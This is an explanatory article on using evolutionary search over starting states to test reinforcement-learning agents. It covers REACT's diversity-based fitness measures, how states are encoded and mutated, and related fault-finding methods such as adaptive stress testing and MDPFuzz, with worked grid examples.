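# Evolving initial states to test reinforcement-learning agents, and how diversity and certainty conflict in the fitness function

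## Why and how a trained agent is tested from other starting points

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. After training, developers usually judge the agent by the reward it collects from the starting conditions it trained on. This is weak evidence of how it will behave from other starting conditions. One line of research therefore uses evolutionary search, a family of optimisation methods loosely modelled on natural selection, to find a small set of starting conditions that reveals the range of the agent's behaviour or the variety of its failures.

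In *REACT*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues at LMU Munich (2024) trained an agent to cross an 11 by 11 grid and reach a target. Reaching the target adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an attempt ends after at most 100 steps. Training always began in the same cell, and from there the trained agent reaches the target in 16 steps and scores 34. It also reaches the target from most of the other cells they tried. From some cells, however, it uses up all 100 steps without arriving and scores −100, a failure that testing only from the training cell would miss.

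The researchers stopped training after 35,000 steps, when the agent had only just begun to reach the target reliably, because they wanted a policy with gaps. The example shows that an agent can score well from one start and fail from another, but it doesn't show how often that happens in fully trained agents.

*Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same work, notes that the grid's outer ring is wall, which leaves 81 cells. The agent could be run from every one of them without a search, but there are nearly two trillion ways to choose ten of those runs to show to somebody. In the robot-arm task of the 2024 paper, an initial state consists of six continuous coordinates, three for the gripper and three for its target, so trying every start is impossible.

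### States, policies and runs

Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*. A transition rule P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward function assigns a number to each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. On the grid, the state is the cell the agent occupies.

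The policy is what the agent has learned. Written π(*a* | *s*), it gives each action a probability in each state; in current practice a neural network computes these probabilities. Put the agent in an initial state *s*₀, let it act according to π until the attempt ends, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a run. The literature also calls it a trajectory, rollout or episode. The return is the total reward collected in the run: 50 − 16 = 34 in the example. (During training, algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, in which a factor γ below 1 shrinks rewards that come later.)

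Every Markov decision process has an initial-state distribution μ, which gives the probability of starting in each state. Altmann and colleagues put all of that probability on a single cell during training, then tested the agent from starts spread over the grid. Other researchers test only from starts that could have come up in training. If an agent fails from one of those, training did not fully cover the task it was meant to teach. If it fails from a new start, it has failed to generalise, and whether this matters depends on whether that start will ever occur in use.

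The tester changes only the initial state *s*₀ and keeps the policy π and the rules of the environment fixed. If the agent samples its actions from π, or the environment has randomness, the same start can succeed in one run and fail in another, so each start has a probability of failure.

### Searches that keep one solution and searches that keep many

An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies and culls a population of candidate solutions. Here each candidate is an initial state. To score one, the program places the agent in that state, records the run, and computes a number from it, called the candidate's fitness. In terms borrowed from biology, the stored description of the initial state is the genotype, and the resulting run is the phenotype.

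In each generation, the program selects parents from the population, favouring those with high fitness. Crossover combines parts of two parents into a new candidate, so starts at row 2, column 7 and row 8, column 3 might produce a start at row 2, column 3. Mutation randomly changes a single candidate, for instance by changing its column from 3 to 4. The program then runs the agent from each new start, scores the runs, and removes the weakest candidates until the population is back to its original size.

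This loop doesn't need a formula that connects the start to the score. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, count evolutionary algorithms among the "black box" methods, which need only a way to measure how well a candidate does. That suits this problem because the fitness depends on the starting cell through a neural network and a simulator, and moving the start by one cell may change nothing or send the agent in another direction.

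Mouret and Clune observe, however, that ordinary evolutionary algorithms tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, even when their designers add mechanisms to keep the population diverse. If a tester set the fitness to reward long runs, the search would probably finish with ten starts from the same corner of the grid, all making the agent go wrong in the same way.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, address deception, where a fitness function that measures progress towards a goal steers the search away from it. For example, a robot scored on its straight-line distance to the exit of a maze will get stuck in a dead end near the exit, since every way out makes the score worse for a while. Their remedy, novelty search, drops the goal from the fitness function. The user defines a distance between behaviours, and the search favours candidates whose behaviour is unlike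 what it has already produced. Lehman and Stanley found that this significantly outperformed a search that aimed at the objective, both in maze navigation and in two-legged walking. Mouret and Clune report that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large, since the search can keep finding new behaviours without finding any useful ones, and that many researchers have responded by combining novelty with performance.

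MAP-Elites, Mouret and Clune's algorithm, treats performance and novelty separately. The user chooses a few features that distinguish solutions, together called the behaviour descriptor, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. These intervals form a grid of cells, called the archive, and each cell keeps the best solution found so far whose features fall within its intervals. The algorithm first adds some random solutions to the archive. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a modified copy of its solution, and measures the copy's features and performance. It puts the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

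Mouret and Clune illustrate the idea with robot designs. In a simplified version with four cells, the features are height (tall or short) and weight (heavy or light), and performance is speed. The first random design is tall and heavy and moves at 0.4 metres a second, so it goes in the tall-heavy cell. A second tall, heavy design moves at 0.6 and replaces it. A short, light design reaches 1.1 and goes in its own cell. The algorithm then makes a varied copy of this fastest robot, and the copy is short and heavy, with a speed of only 0.3. MAP-Elites keeps the copy because the short-heavy cell was empty, whereas an ordinary search would discard it as the slowest robot so far. Any later short, heavy robot that moves faster than 0.3 will replace it. The fourth cell may stay empty, either because no tall, light robot can exist or because the search never found one, and we can't tell which from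 the archive.

Researchers call this family of methods quality-diversity search, or illumination. Mouret and Clune also claimed that MAP-Elites often finds a better single best solution than conventional optimisers do. That claim deserves less weight than their description of the algorithm, because they posted the paper as a preliminary draft and warned that they would redo all the experiments. The method also takes a lot of computing time. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) note in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations, so testing an agent with it takes a great many runs.

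In the same paper, Vassiliades and Mouret argue that solutions with widely spread behaviours also have widely spread genotypes only when the mapping between the two is linear, and that the best solutions of all the niches tend to lie together in one part of the search space. Applied to the grid, this means that ten starting cells spaced evenly across the floor may not give ten different kinds of run, because the agent may do the same thing from nine of them. A search for variety therefore has to measure it in the runs rather than in the starting cells.

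### Looking for faults

A tester can use these tools for either of two aims. The older aim is to find faults, meaning runs in which the agent breaks a stated requirement, for example by crashing or falling. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) surveys 18 papers on checking such policies and describes how genetic algorithms, the most familiar kind of evolutionary algorithm, are used to find faults. The algorithm breeds new test cases, runs the policy on each to compute its fitness, sets aside those that exposed wrong behaviour, and selects the parents of the next round. To recognise wrong behaviour, it needs what software testers call an oracle, a rule that decides whether an outcome is acceptable. This rule is easy to write for collisions, but harder for a robot that gets to the right place by an odd route, because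 somebody first has to decide what counts as odd.

Some early work on this kind of fault-finding came from aviation, though it did not use evolution and at first did not vary the starting state. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) used reinforcement learning to find failures in the system under test. An adversarial agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as how the pilots fly when no alert is active, and learns to cause a failure. In many settings some freak sequence of events can always do so, such as an oncoming car swerving into the lane at the last moment, so the method looks for the most likely path to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the reward. The adversary receives a bonus if the run ends in failure and a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does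 not. At every earlier step it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so an adversary that maximises its total reward also maximises the likelihood of the whole sequence.

The researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, then under development as the next standard for collision avoidance. Of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, 18 ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond to an alert. The 18 per cent is not an accident rate, because the encounters came from a distribution chosen to make trouble likely, and an adversary then tried to cause a collision in each one. For each encounter, the program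 sampled an initial state and held it fixed throughout the search. In the other 82 cases, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody can tell whether the search missed a collision or whether none was reachable from that initial state.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) searches over an agent's starting conditions. To be reasonably confident that an agent fails less often than once in *n* runs, a tester who samples starts at random needs at least *n* runs, and for rare, catastrophic failures *n* is enormous. One agent in the paper controlled a simulated humanoid body and had to keep it standing from a given arrangement of its joints. The typical trained agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would need more than 300,000 runs, which is more than training had used, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fall. Most testers would stop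 sooner and could easily conclude that the agent never fell.

An optimiser gets little information in such a case, since nearly every run ends without a fall. Uesato and colleagues therefore learned from weaker versions of the same agent. The agent falls often early in training, and they used those records to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting condition. The tester then draws a batch of starts, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. Across five humanoid agents, this method found a fall with a median of 3,100 times fewer runs than random testing. It assumes, as they state, that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. Replaying the starts that had caused falls during training is simpler but proved unreliable. For one humanoid agent, the replay produced no falls, although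 the agent still fell from other starts.

These results concern agents from 2018, and their lasting contribution is the idea of searching over starting states. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) took a step in the same direction. Its example is a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, where a start 30 metres away may play out quite differently from one at 40. Earlier versions of adaptive stress testing needed a separately trained adversary for every starting condition. This version trains a single adversary that takes the start as an input, given as the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian, with the car anywhere from 26.25 to 43.75 metres away. The adversary can look for a likely collision from any start in that range. Training still draws the starts at random, so it covers the range without selecting the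 starts from which a tester would learn most.

An efficient search for failures can still lack variety. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, often ones that no driver could have avoided. They built knowledge about driving into the search and found a wider range of failures. Fifty recordings of one accident teach an engineer about only that accident, so variety matters in fault-finding too.

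### Showing a person the range of behaviour

The other aim is to help a person understand the agent. The test produces a small set of runs for that person to watch, which this literature calls demonstrations. A run in which nothing goes wrong may be worth including. No oracle is needed because the viewer judges the behavior. Altmann and colleagues cite viewer fatigue as the reason for keeping the set small, and they settled on ten demonstrations for the grid. Because the output is a set of runs, the whole population matters, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search would report only its best member.

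This is also why they leave reward out of the fitness. A search for high returns would fill the set with direct walks to the target, which everyone already expected from the training score. A search for low returns would pick out failures and hide the agent's competence. Neither would show what the agent does in general. Because the search doesn't use the returns, the researchers can also check afterwards whether the chosen runs span a wider range of returns than randomly chosen ones do. On the grid this check is not entirely independent, because each step there subtracts a point, so a search that favours runs of different extent will automatically spread the returns to some degree.

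Other methods with the same aim rely on reward. HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier technique that Altmann and colleagues compare with REACT, summarises an agent's behaviour by showing the moments when a different action would have changed the expected return most. These are excerpts, whereas REACT shows each run from beginning to end.

Because the fitness function leaves out reward, it scores a harmless detour as highly as a disaster if both look equally unusual. However, every run gets a graded score whether or not it fails, so the search avoids the long stretches without a signal between failures that Uesato and colleagues had to work around.

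REACT uses three quantities in place of reward. Local diversity is the share of possible positions that a single run visits. Population diversity, which the REACT papers call global diversity, is the distance from a run to its nearest neighbour among the runs currently in the set. Certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took during the run, so an agent that splits its probability about evenly between two moves at every step scores low.

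## How initial states are encoded, varied and selected

REACT combines these quantities into a single score, the joint fitness, and passes it to a fairly ordinary genetic algorithm. Each starting position is encoded as a string of bits, and how those bits are translated into positions determines which positions the algorithm tries often and how far it moves from one attempt to the next.

### The loop

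The program first draws *p* initial states at random, where *p* is the population size, and discards any that cannot produce a run. It records one run from each remaining state and then deletes consecutive duplicate states, so five steps spent pushing against a wall count as one visit to the cell beside it. Altmann and colleagues do this to make runs easier to compare, but the length of a record then no longer shows how many steps the agent took. If an agent stands still for all 100 steps, its record is one cell long, and only its return of −100 distinguishes it from a very quick success. The record of an agent that paces between two cells keeps its full length, because no two consecutive entries match.

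Next, the program scores the runs one at a time, comparing each with those already in the set and then adding it to the set. Once all *p* runs have a score, the program creates new initial states. It chooses parents by tournament selection, picking a few candidates at random and taking the fittest. Fitter candidates therefore become parents more often, but a weak one can still be chosen if the others picked are weaker. Single-point crossover cuts two parents' bit strings at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Mutation copies a random member of the population and flips one randomly chosen bit in the copy. The original stays in the population, so a mutation can never destroy a good candidate.

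The program scores the offspring's runs in the same way and keeps the *p* fittest candidates, old or new. It deletes the runs of the other candidates, so later offspring have to differ only from the survivors. After a fixed number of generations, the remaining *p* runs are the demonstrations.

Scoring the runs in sequence helps keep out duplicates. If two offspring lead to the same run, the first may score well, but the second has an identical neighbour and gets zero for population diversity. In the 2024 version of the algorithm, sequential scoring also favours early candidates, because each is scored only once, on arrival, and the distance to the nearest neighbour can only shrink as more runs join the set. The third candidate has to differ from only two runs, but one from a late generation has to differ from at least *p*. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this advantage for the initial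 candidates.

Running each initial state once is enough only if the initial state determines the outcome. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt MDPFuzz, a fault-finding program that also varies the initial state. Some of their simulators contained random elements, which they fixed where they could so that the same initial state always gave the same result. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, fixing the random seed also fixed the shape of the ground, so their tests covered landings on only one landscape. In the driving simulator CARLA, other vehicles choose their direction at junctions at random, and Mazouni and Gotlieb knew of no way to control this.

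### From bits to a starting cell

On the grid, the program encodes the row and column of the start separately. Without the outer wall, each can take nine values, from 0 to 8. No number of bits fits nine values exactly, because three bits give eight codes and four give sixteen.

Altmann and colleagues solve this by stretching the codes over the available values. If a coordinate runs from *x*min to *x*max and its *m* bits spell the integer *k*, then

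*x* = ⌊ (*k* / 2^*m*) · (*x*max + 1 − *x*min) + *x*min ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For the grid this reduces to *x* = ⌊9*k* / 2^*m*⌋. With four bits, the code 0110 is the integer 6, and 9 × 6 / 16 = 3.375, so the coordinate is 3. Working through all sixteen codes gives the following.

| Coordinate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers *k* that lead to it | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8 | 9, 10 | 11, 12 | 13, 14 | 15 |

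Seven values have two codes each, while 4 and 8 have one, so a random code is twice as likely to give row 3 as row 4. Longer codes reduce the difference. Five bits give 32 codes, so each value has three or four, and the most likely values are 1.33 times as likely as the least likely. Six bits give 64 codes, so eight values have seven codes each and the ninth has eight, which lowers the ratio to 1.14.

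Altmann and colleagues checked this by generating 81,000 random starts for each code length from four to eight bits and plotting where they fell. They recommend a length at which no state is more than 1.25 times as likely as another, and chose six bits per coordinate, or twelve for a complete start. Their ratios are for a single coordinate, but a cell has two and the ratios multiply, so with four bits some cells are four times as likely as others. With six bits, the corner cell at row 0, column 0 is about 1.31 times as likely as most of the grid, slightly above their limit. This bias is too small to matter much, and selection soon outweighs it, but it also affects the random baseline in their experiments, which is the first population before any evolution.

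### How far a mutation moves the start

The bits of a coordinate have very different weights. For example, the six-bit code 010110 is the integer 22, which gives coordinate 3. Flipping the first bit adds 32 and moves the start four cells to coordinate 7, a distance of almost half the grid. Flipping the second bit instead gives coordinate 0, flipping the third gives 4, and flipping either the fourth or the fifth gives 2. Flipping the last bit turns 22 into 23, which still rounds down to coordinate 3, so the mutation leaves the start in the same cell.

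These idle mutations are common. Of the 384 possible single-bit flips in a six-bit code (64 codes with six bits each), 136, or 35 per cent, leave the coordinate unchanged. With four bits, only 12.5 per cent do. Longer codes therefore spread the random starts more evenly but waste more mutations. If the policy always does the same thing from the same start, each idle mutation uses one run and produces a copy that adds nothing to population diversity. Mazouni and Gotlieb found a similar flaw in the original code of MDPFuzz, where about 20 per cent of the mutations for one walking task changed nothing. Correcting it made no difference to the results for that task, which suggests that idle mutations at this rate do little harm.

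Short codes have a different weakness, which is that neighbouring cells can have very different codes. With four bits, coordinate 4 has the single code 1000, and coordinate 3 has 0110 and 0111. Moving between them takes at least three bit flips, so no single mutation can do it.

Crossover can also produce starts that resemble neither parent. A cut between the row bits and the column bits only recombines whole coordinates, but a cut inside the row bits can create a new row. For example, with 010010 for row 2 and 111100 for row 8, a cut after the first bit gives 011100, which is row 3. According to Altmann and colleagues, their encoding and high rates of crossover and mutation together produce offspring that start further away. This suits a search for variety better than a search for the exact edge of a failure region, which takes many small steps.

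For continuous coordinates the program leaves out the rounding:

*x* = *k* / (2^*m* − 1) · (*x*max − *x*min) + *x*min

The divisor is now 2^*m* − 1, so the last code maps exactly to the maximum. Neighbouring codes are (*x*max − *x*min) / (2^*m* − 1) apart. In FetchReach, the robot-arm task, Altmann and colleagues used nine bits per coordinate. During training the target appears inside a cube with sides of 0.3, so nine bits give steps of about 0.0006. Flipping the highest bit moves a coordinate by 0.15, half the range, but seven of the nine possible flips move it by less than 0.05, the distance within which the task counts the target as reached. Every flip here changes the coordinate, though many will barely change the run.

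A FetchReach initial state has six coordinates, encoded in 54 bits. They include the target's position because the researchers wanted to remove every random factor from the runs. If the simulator placed the target at random, the same 54 bits could produce different runs.

### Choosing the settings

For the grid, Altmann and colleagues chose a population of 10 over 40 generations, with a crossover rate of 0.75 and a mutation rate of 0.5. These rates produce roughly eight children and five mutants per generation. They also tried four other pairs of rates, including 0.5 for crossover and 0.75 for mutation. Low crossover with high mutation did not vary run lengths significantly more than random starts did. The evolved sets had more varied returns than the random ones, partly because random search sometimes missed the starts from which the agent stands still.

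Forty generations seem to be enough. In the 2024 experiments, fitness rose only slightly over the last ten generations, and the researchers concluded that the search had converged.

The population size matters more, because it is also the number of runs that somebody has to watch. Altmann and colleagues tried evolving larger populations and showing only the ten best candidates. Over four runs of the algorithm, they recorded when new candidates last entered the population. In larger populations, new candidates kept entering for longer, since selection was less severe and left room for weak ones. Yet the top of the ranking stopped changing sooner, because each newcomer had more runs to differ from, while the initial candidates already had good scores from easier comparisons.

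Altmann and colleagues keep the population small partly because the ranking settles early in larger ones. This only weakly supports that choice, since a ranking that settles early is not necessarily bad. A larger first draw may already contain a good set, which leaves evolution little to improve. They argue more persuasively that the ten most extreme runs out of a hundred would give a viewer a distorted picture of the agent, so the set should include some unremarkable behaviour too.

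These settings also belong to one small grid. For FetchReach, preliminary studies led the researchers to a population of 30 and 1,000 generations.

### Valid and solvable starts

REACT filters out only starts that cannot produce a run. This is sufficient on the open grid, where nothing blocks the agent and any two free cells are at most 16 steps apart, so the agent can succeed from every start well within the 100-step limit. A score of −100 on this grid is therefore due to the policy.

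Most other environments have some starts from which every agent fails. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) excludes such starts from its definition of a fault. It adapts fuzzing, a standard software-testing method that feeds a program many random and slightly altered inputs to make it fail, by using initial states as the inputs. MDPFuzz keeps a pool of initial states, alters one, runs the policy from it, and records the start if the run reaches a crash, meaning any dangerous state that the tester has specified. A start *s*₀ counts as crash-triggering only if it is valid and solvable and the run reaches a crash state at some step *t* > 0. "Solvable" means that an optimal policy starting from *s*₀ would never enter a crash state.

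The program enforces this in a step called Mutate_Validate. It makes small changes, such as adding random noise to the position of a car, and admits the new start only if it is legitimate. How it checks this differs from one environment to another:

- In CARLA, it changes the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and the simulator itself rejects abnormal arrangements. The tested car starts at rest, and the environment ensures that the other vehicles won't cause a crash, so standing still is always a safe option.
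- In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged agent crosses rough ground, it changes the sequence of obstacles. It keeps the first stretch flat and puts flat ground between hurdles so that a good walker can get past them.
- In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system from the ACAS X family, it changes the positions and speeds of both aircraft and caps their speed at 1,100 feet per second.
- In Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, it starts them apart and at rest.

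These checks are more convincing for CARLA and BipedalWalker, where the reader can see why a safe course of action exists, than for ACAS Xu. Pang and colleagues state that for ACAS Xu they used only initial states from which the aircraft could avoid a collision, but a speed limit alone would not ensure this, because two aircraft flying head-on at permitted speeds can still be too close to avoid one.

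Checks on the starts can also fail because of a programming error. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the original Coop Navi code stored references to its initial states instead of copies. Each stored state therefore changed during its run, and the pool filled with final states in which the agents had already collided or finished. MDPFuzz then altered those states and used them as new starts. Runs from such starts tend to end almost at once, and the corrected program carried out less than half as many tests in the same time. The condition *t* > 0 rules out a start that is itself a crash, but a start one step away from an unavoidable crash can still get through.

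### Starts that the agent would never reach

An initial state can be valid and solvable but still never occur. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide states by whether and how an agent can reach them from the training start. On-policy states are those the agent reaches with more than some very small probability when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those it does not reach this way but some other policy would. Unreachable states are those no policy would reach from that start, although the environment's rules still apply in them.

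In their example, every move on the grid takes the agent one column to the right. An agent that starts halfway up the left side can never get to the upper left corner, but it can still reach the goal if a tester places it there. On REACT's open grid, the agent can also move back, so it could have entered any of the 81 cells during training. The cells that the finished policy never visits are therefore off-policy but still reachable, and a failure there is a gap in what the agent learned.

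What a bad run from an unreachable start shows depends on why the tester is asking. Suppose a simulator places a floor-cleaning robot on top of a table and the robot drives off the edge. If nobody will ever put the robot on a table, this run doesn't add to the estimated risk of using it, and a fault count that includes it is too high. It may still reveal how the policy works. Witty and colleagues tested agents on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the line segments of a board. They filled in one segment before the game began, which produced a state that could never occur in training and left the player at least as close to completing the level. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. Nobody would lose sleep over that particular board, but an agent that had learned the game in general terms should have coped with it. (The agents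 dated from 2018, so the size of the drop says little about current ones.)

*Explore-Go (2024)* suggests how such failures arise. An agent that learns to act well only in the states an optimal policy visits may come to rely on a coincidence, such as a background colour that happens to go with the right action, and then fail when the colour changes. Training on more of the reachable states removes the coincidence, which makes the policy more likely to cope with unreachable states too. If this is right, a failure from an impossible start can come from a weakness that also affects possible starts. To check, the tester has to look for the same failure from a possible start.

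Witty and colleagues describe ways to get starting states that are certain to be reachable. A tester can let the agent act normally and then force it to take a few random actions, have it take over from a human player partway through a game, or start it in a state from the middle of another agent's run. A state found in any of these ways can arise under the rules of the training environment, but whether it will arise in use depends on where people start the agent and what disturbs it.

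### Starts from which no policy could succeed

A car that starts five metres from a wall at motorway speed will crash under any policy, so the crash is no evidence that the tested policy is worse than another. Corso and colleagues wanted to keep unavoidable accidents like this out of adaptive stress testing.

A fairer measure than the return is the gap

*v*\*(*s*₀) − *v*π(*s*₀)

where *v*π(*s*₀) is the return that the policy π can expect from the start and *v*\*(*s*₀) is the best that any policy could expect. For the doomed car, both values are low and the gap is small. The gap also works in environments with an element of chance, where even the best policy sometimes crashes and "solvable" is no longer a matter of yes or no.

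The best possible return is usually unknown, so Witty and colleagues train separate benchmark agents on the altered conditions and compare the results. If a benchmark agent succeeds from a start where the tested agent crashes, the start is solvable and the tested policy is at fault. If the benchmark agent also crashes, it remains unclear whether the start is solvable, because a third agent might do better.

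A start from which the agent cannot succeed can still help a viewer understand the agent. When a collision is unavoidable, for example, a car that brakes hard behaves differently from one that accelerates, even though both crash. A search like REACT's therefore need not exclude runs from unsolvable starts. But viewers need to know that the start was unsolvable, or the demonstration will make the policy look incompetent.

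### Variables that the position leaves out

On the grid, the agent's cell is the entire state, but in a physical task what happens next also depends on speeds and joint angles. In Cart Pole, an agent keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it. A pole that leans slightly to the left while swinging back towards the centre needs a different response from one with the same lean that is falling further, so Mazouni and Gotlieb include the velocities of the cart and the pole in each initial state. Their Lunar Lander tests vary the force that the simulator applies to the spacecraft at the start. The spacecraft always begins at the top centre of the screen, so encoding only its position would give every test the same code.

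FetchReach has this problem in a milder form. Three coordinates give the gripper's position, but an arm with several joints can often hold its gripper in the same place with its elbow in different positions. The simulator therefore has to fill in the joint angles and speeds. If it fills them in at random, two runs from the same encoding can differ, and the search may keep a start by chance. Always using the same resting posture makes the runs repeatable but limits the search to starts in that posture.

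A failure from an incompletely encoded state is still real if the complete state was valid and solvable, but it can't be attributed to position alone, since the agent might succeed from the same place at a different speed. Good runs need more caution, because when CARLA starts every tested car at rest, a clean record doesn't show how the policy would handle a car that is already moving when it takes control. Starting at rest also made those tests easy to prove solvable, so adding speed to the encoding would both widen the search and weaken the guarantee of solvability.

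Complete states taken from other agents' runs avoid the omission because they include speeds and joint angles. But they are harder to breed. Combining half of one arm's joint angles with half of another's may put the elbow through the table, so the program would have to check that every child is valid before running the policy.

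## Diversity within a run and across the population

Two of REACT's three quantities measure variety. Local diversity measures it within a single run, and population diversity measures it across the set. Both depend only on the agent's positions, not on its actions or rewards.

### Ground covered within a run

Local diversity is the number of different positions the agent visits divided by the number of possible positions:

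*D*local(τ) = |positions in τ| / |possible positions|

Here τ is the run, and the vertical bars denote the number of distinct elements. The agent can occupy 81 cells of the 11 by 11 grid. Its 16-step run from the training cell covers 17 of them, including the first and last, so the local diversity is 17/81, or 0.21. If the agent never moves, the run scores 1/81, or 0.01.

Altmann and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the agent has strayed from the optimal path, which holds when comparing successful runs from the same start but not from different starts. An agent that starts *d* steps from the target must visit at least *d* + 1 cells to reach it, so a direct walk from far away can visit more cells than a detour from nearby. For example, an agent that starts two steps from the target and reaches it in six steps without revisiting a cell visits seven cells and scores 0.09, less than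 half the score of the direct 16-step walk. For successful runs, subtracting (*d* + 1)/81 would correct this, giving the direct walk a score of 0 and the detour 0.05.

Low values of local diversity are ambiguous too. An agent that paces between two cells until time runs out visits 2 of the 81 cells, and so does an agent that starts beside the target and steps onto it. Both runs score 0.02, although the first fails completely and the second is perfect. The joint fitness rewards a run for differing from the others in local diversity, so a low value is not a disadvantage in itself. But because these two runs have the same value, local diversity does not help the search keep both.

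A continuous space has infinitely many possible positions, so the formula needs a different denominator. The 2024 paper divides by the length of the run, while the 2025 version sorts positions into discrete cells, which can be counted.

The two methods can give very different results for the same run. In FetchReach, a run lasts 50 steps whether or not the gripper reaches the target. Suppose the gripper goes straight to the target in ten steps and then hovers beside it, shifting slightly at each step and never recording exactly the same position twice. The 2024 formula gives this run 1, the highest possible score. If the cube around the centre, which has sides of 0.3, is instead divided into 1,000 cells with sides of 0.03, and the gripper passes through five cells and hovers in the last, the run scores 5/1,000, or 0.005.

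A gripper that moved through 40 cells would score 0.04 by the second method but still 1 by the first. Even a motionless gripper would score 1 under the 2024 formula if the program counts the length after removing consecutive duplicates, because the record then contains a single position. The 2024 version of local diversity is therefore nearly constant in continuous tasks and gives the search almost no information about how much ground the agent covers.

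Discrete cells solve this, but the score depends on their size. Halving the length of a cell's sides makes eight times as many cells, while a straight path passes through only about twice as many, so its score falls to roughly a quarter. The scores are also very small. With about 50 recorded positions and 1,000 cells, no run can score much above 0.05.

### The distance between two runs

To compare two runs, the program first needs the distance from a single position to a whole run. It uses the straight-line distance to the closest position in that run:

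*d*(*p*, *V*) = the smallest ‖*p* − *q*‖ for any position *q* in *V*

It calculates this for every position in both runs and takes the average:

δ(*U*, *V*) = [ Σ *d*(*p*, *V*) + Σ *d*(*q*, *U*) ] / (|*U*| + |*V*|)

The first sum covers the positions *p* in run *U*, the second covers the positions *q* in run *V*, and |*U*| and |*V*| are the lengths of the two records. Altmann and colleagues adapted this measure from Lin and Su's one-way distance, which compares the tracks of moving objects. Measuring in both directions matters when one run is part of another. The distance from the shorter run to the longer one is then zero, because every position in the shorter run also lies on the longer one, and only the distance from the longer run to the shorter one reflects the difference.

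Finally, the program finds the nearest run in the current set *T* and divides by *L*, the largest distance between any two positions:

*D*population(τ, *T*) = (the smallest δ(τ, *t*) for any other run *t* in *T*) / *L*

For example, in a grid with four rows and five columns, opposite corners are three rows and four columns apart, so *L* is 5. The target is in the top right corner. Run A starts in the top left corner and follows the top row to the target, visiting five cells. Run B starts in the bottom right corner and goes straight up the last column, visiting four.

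The cells of A are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 away from B, and the cells of B are 3, 2, 1 and 0 away from A. These distances add up to 16, so the average over the nine cells is 1.78. Dividing that by *L* gives a population diversity of 0.36.

Suppose the program then adds run C, an exact copy of B. C scores zero however far it is from A, because its nearest neighbour is at distance zero. B keeps its 0.36 because the program scored it before adding C. If the program scored all three runs together, B would also get zero, and the search might discard both copies and lose the behaviour.

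Partial copies score higher than they should. Run D starts one cell to the left of the target and steps onto it. If the policy always takes the same action in the same cell, D only repeats the last step of A, and a viewer learns nothing new from it. But the cells of A are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 away from D, for a total of 6 over seven cells and a score of 0.17, almost half that of B.

The highest possible score is 1, and two runs can reach it only if the agent stands still in opposite corners. Successful runs can never be this far apart. They all contain the target cell, so no cell in one successful run can be further from another than it is from the target. Failed runs that stay away from the target have no such limit, so they have an advantage even though the formula doesn't include reward.

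### Nearest neighbour or average

Altmann and colleagues also describe a more general estimate of an individual's diversity, its average distance to all members of the population. REACT uses the minimum distance instead, and this choice strongly affects which sets of runs the search prefers.

If runs were placed on a line from 0 to 1, with similar runs close together, ten evenly spaced runs would have an average pairwise distance of 0.41. With five runs crowded together at 0 and five at 1, the average would be 0.56. A search that rewarded average distance would therefore favour two clusters of near-copies over an even spread, and a viewer would see two behaviours five times each. If each run were scored by the distance to its nearest neighbour instead, each evenly spaced run would score 0.11 and each clustered run about zero.

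The minimum distance depends on a single neighbour, so one near-copy wipes out the score of a newcomer that is unlike everything else in the set. As a compromise, *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses the average distance to the three nearest neighbours in its version of novelty search. If all three would otherwise be equally far away, a single duplicate lowers the score by a third. But a pair of copies can then survive together, which wastes a place when the viewer will see only ten runs.

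### Different starts, same behaviour

A run includes its starting position, so population diversity partly measures how far apart the starting positions are, which matters most when the policy is good.

Suppose a policy always finds a shortest path to a target in the middle of a nine by nine grid. From each corner, the agent walks clockwise along the wall to its midpoint and then turns towards the target. All four runs take eight steps and show the same competent behaviour, but each scores 0.27 because they approach the target from different sides.

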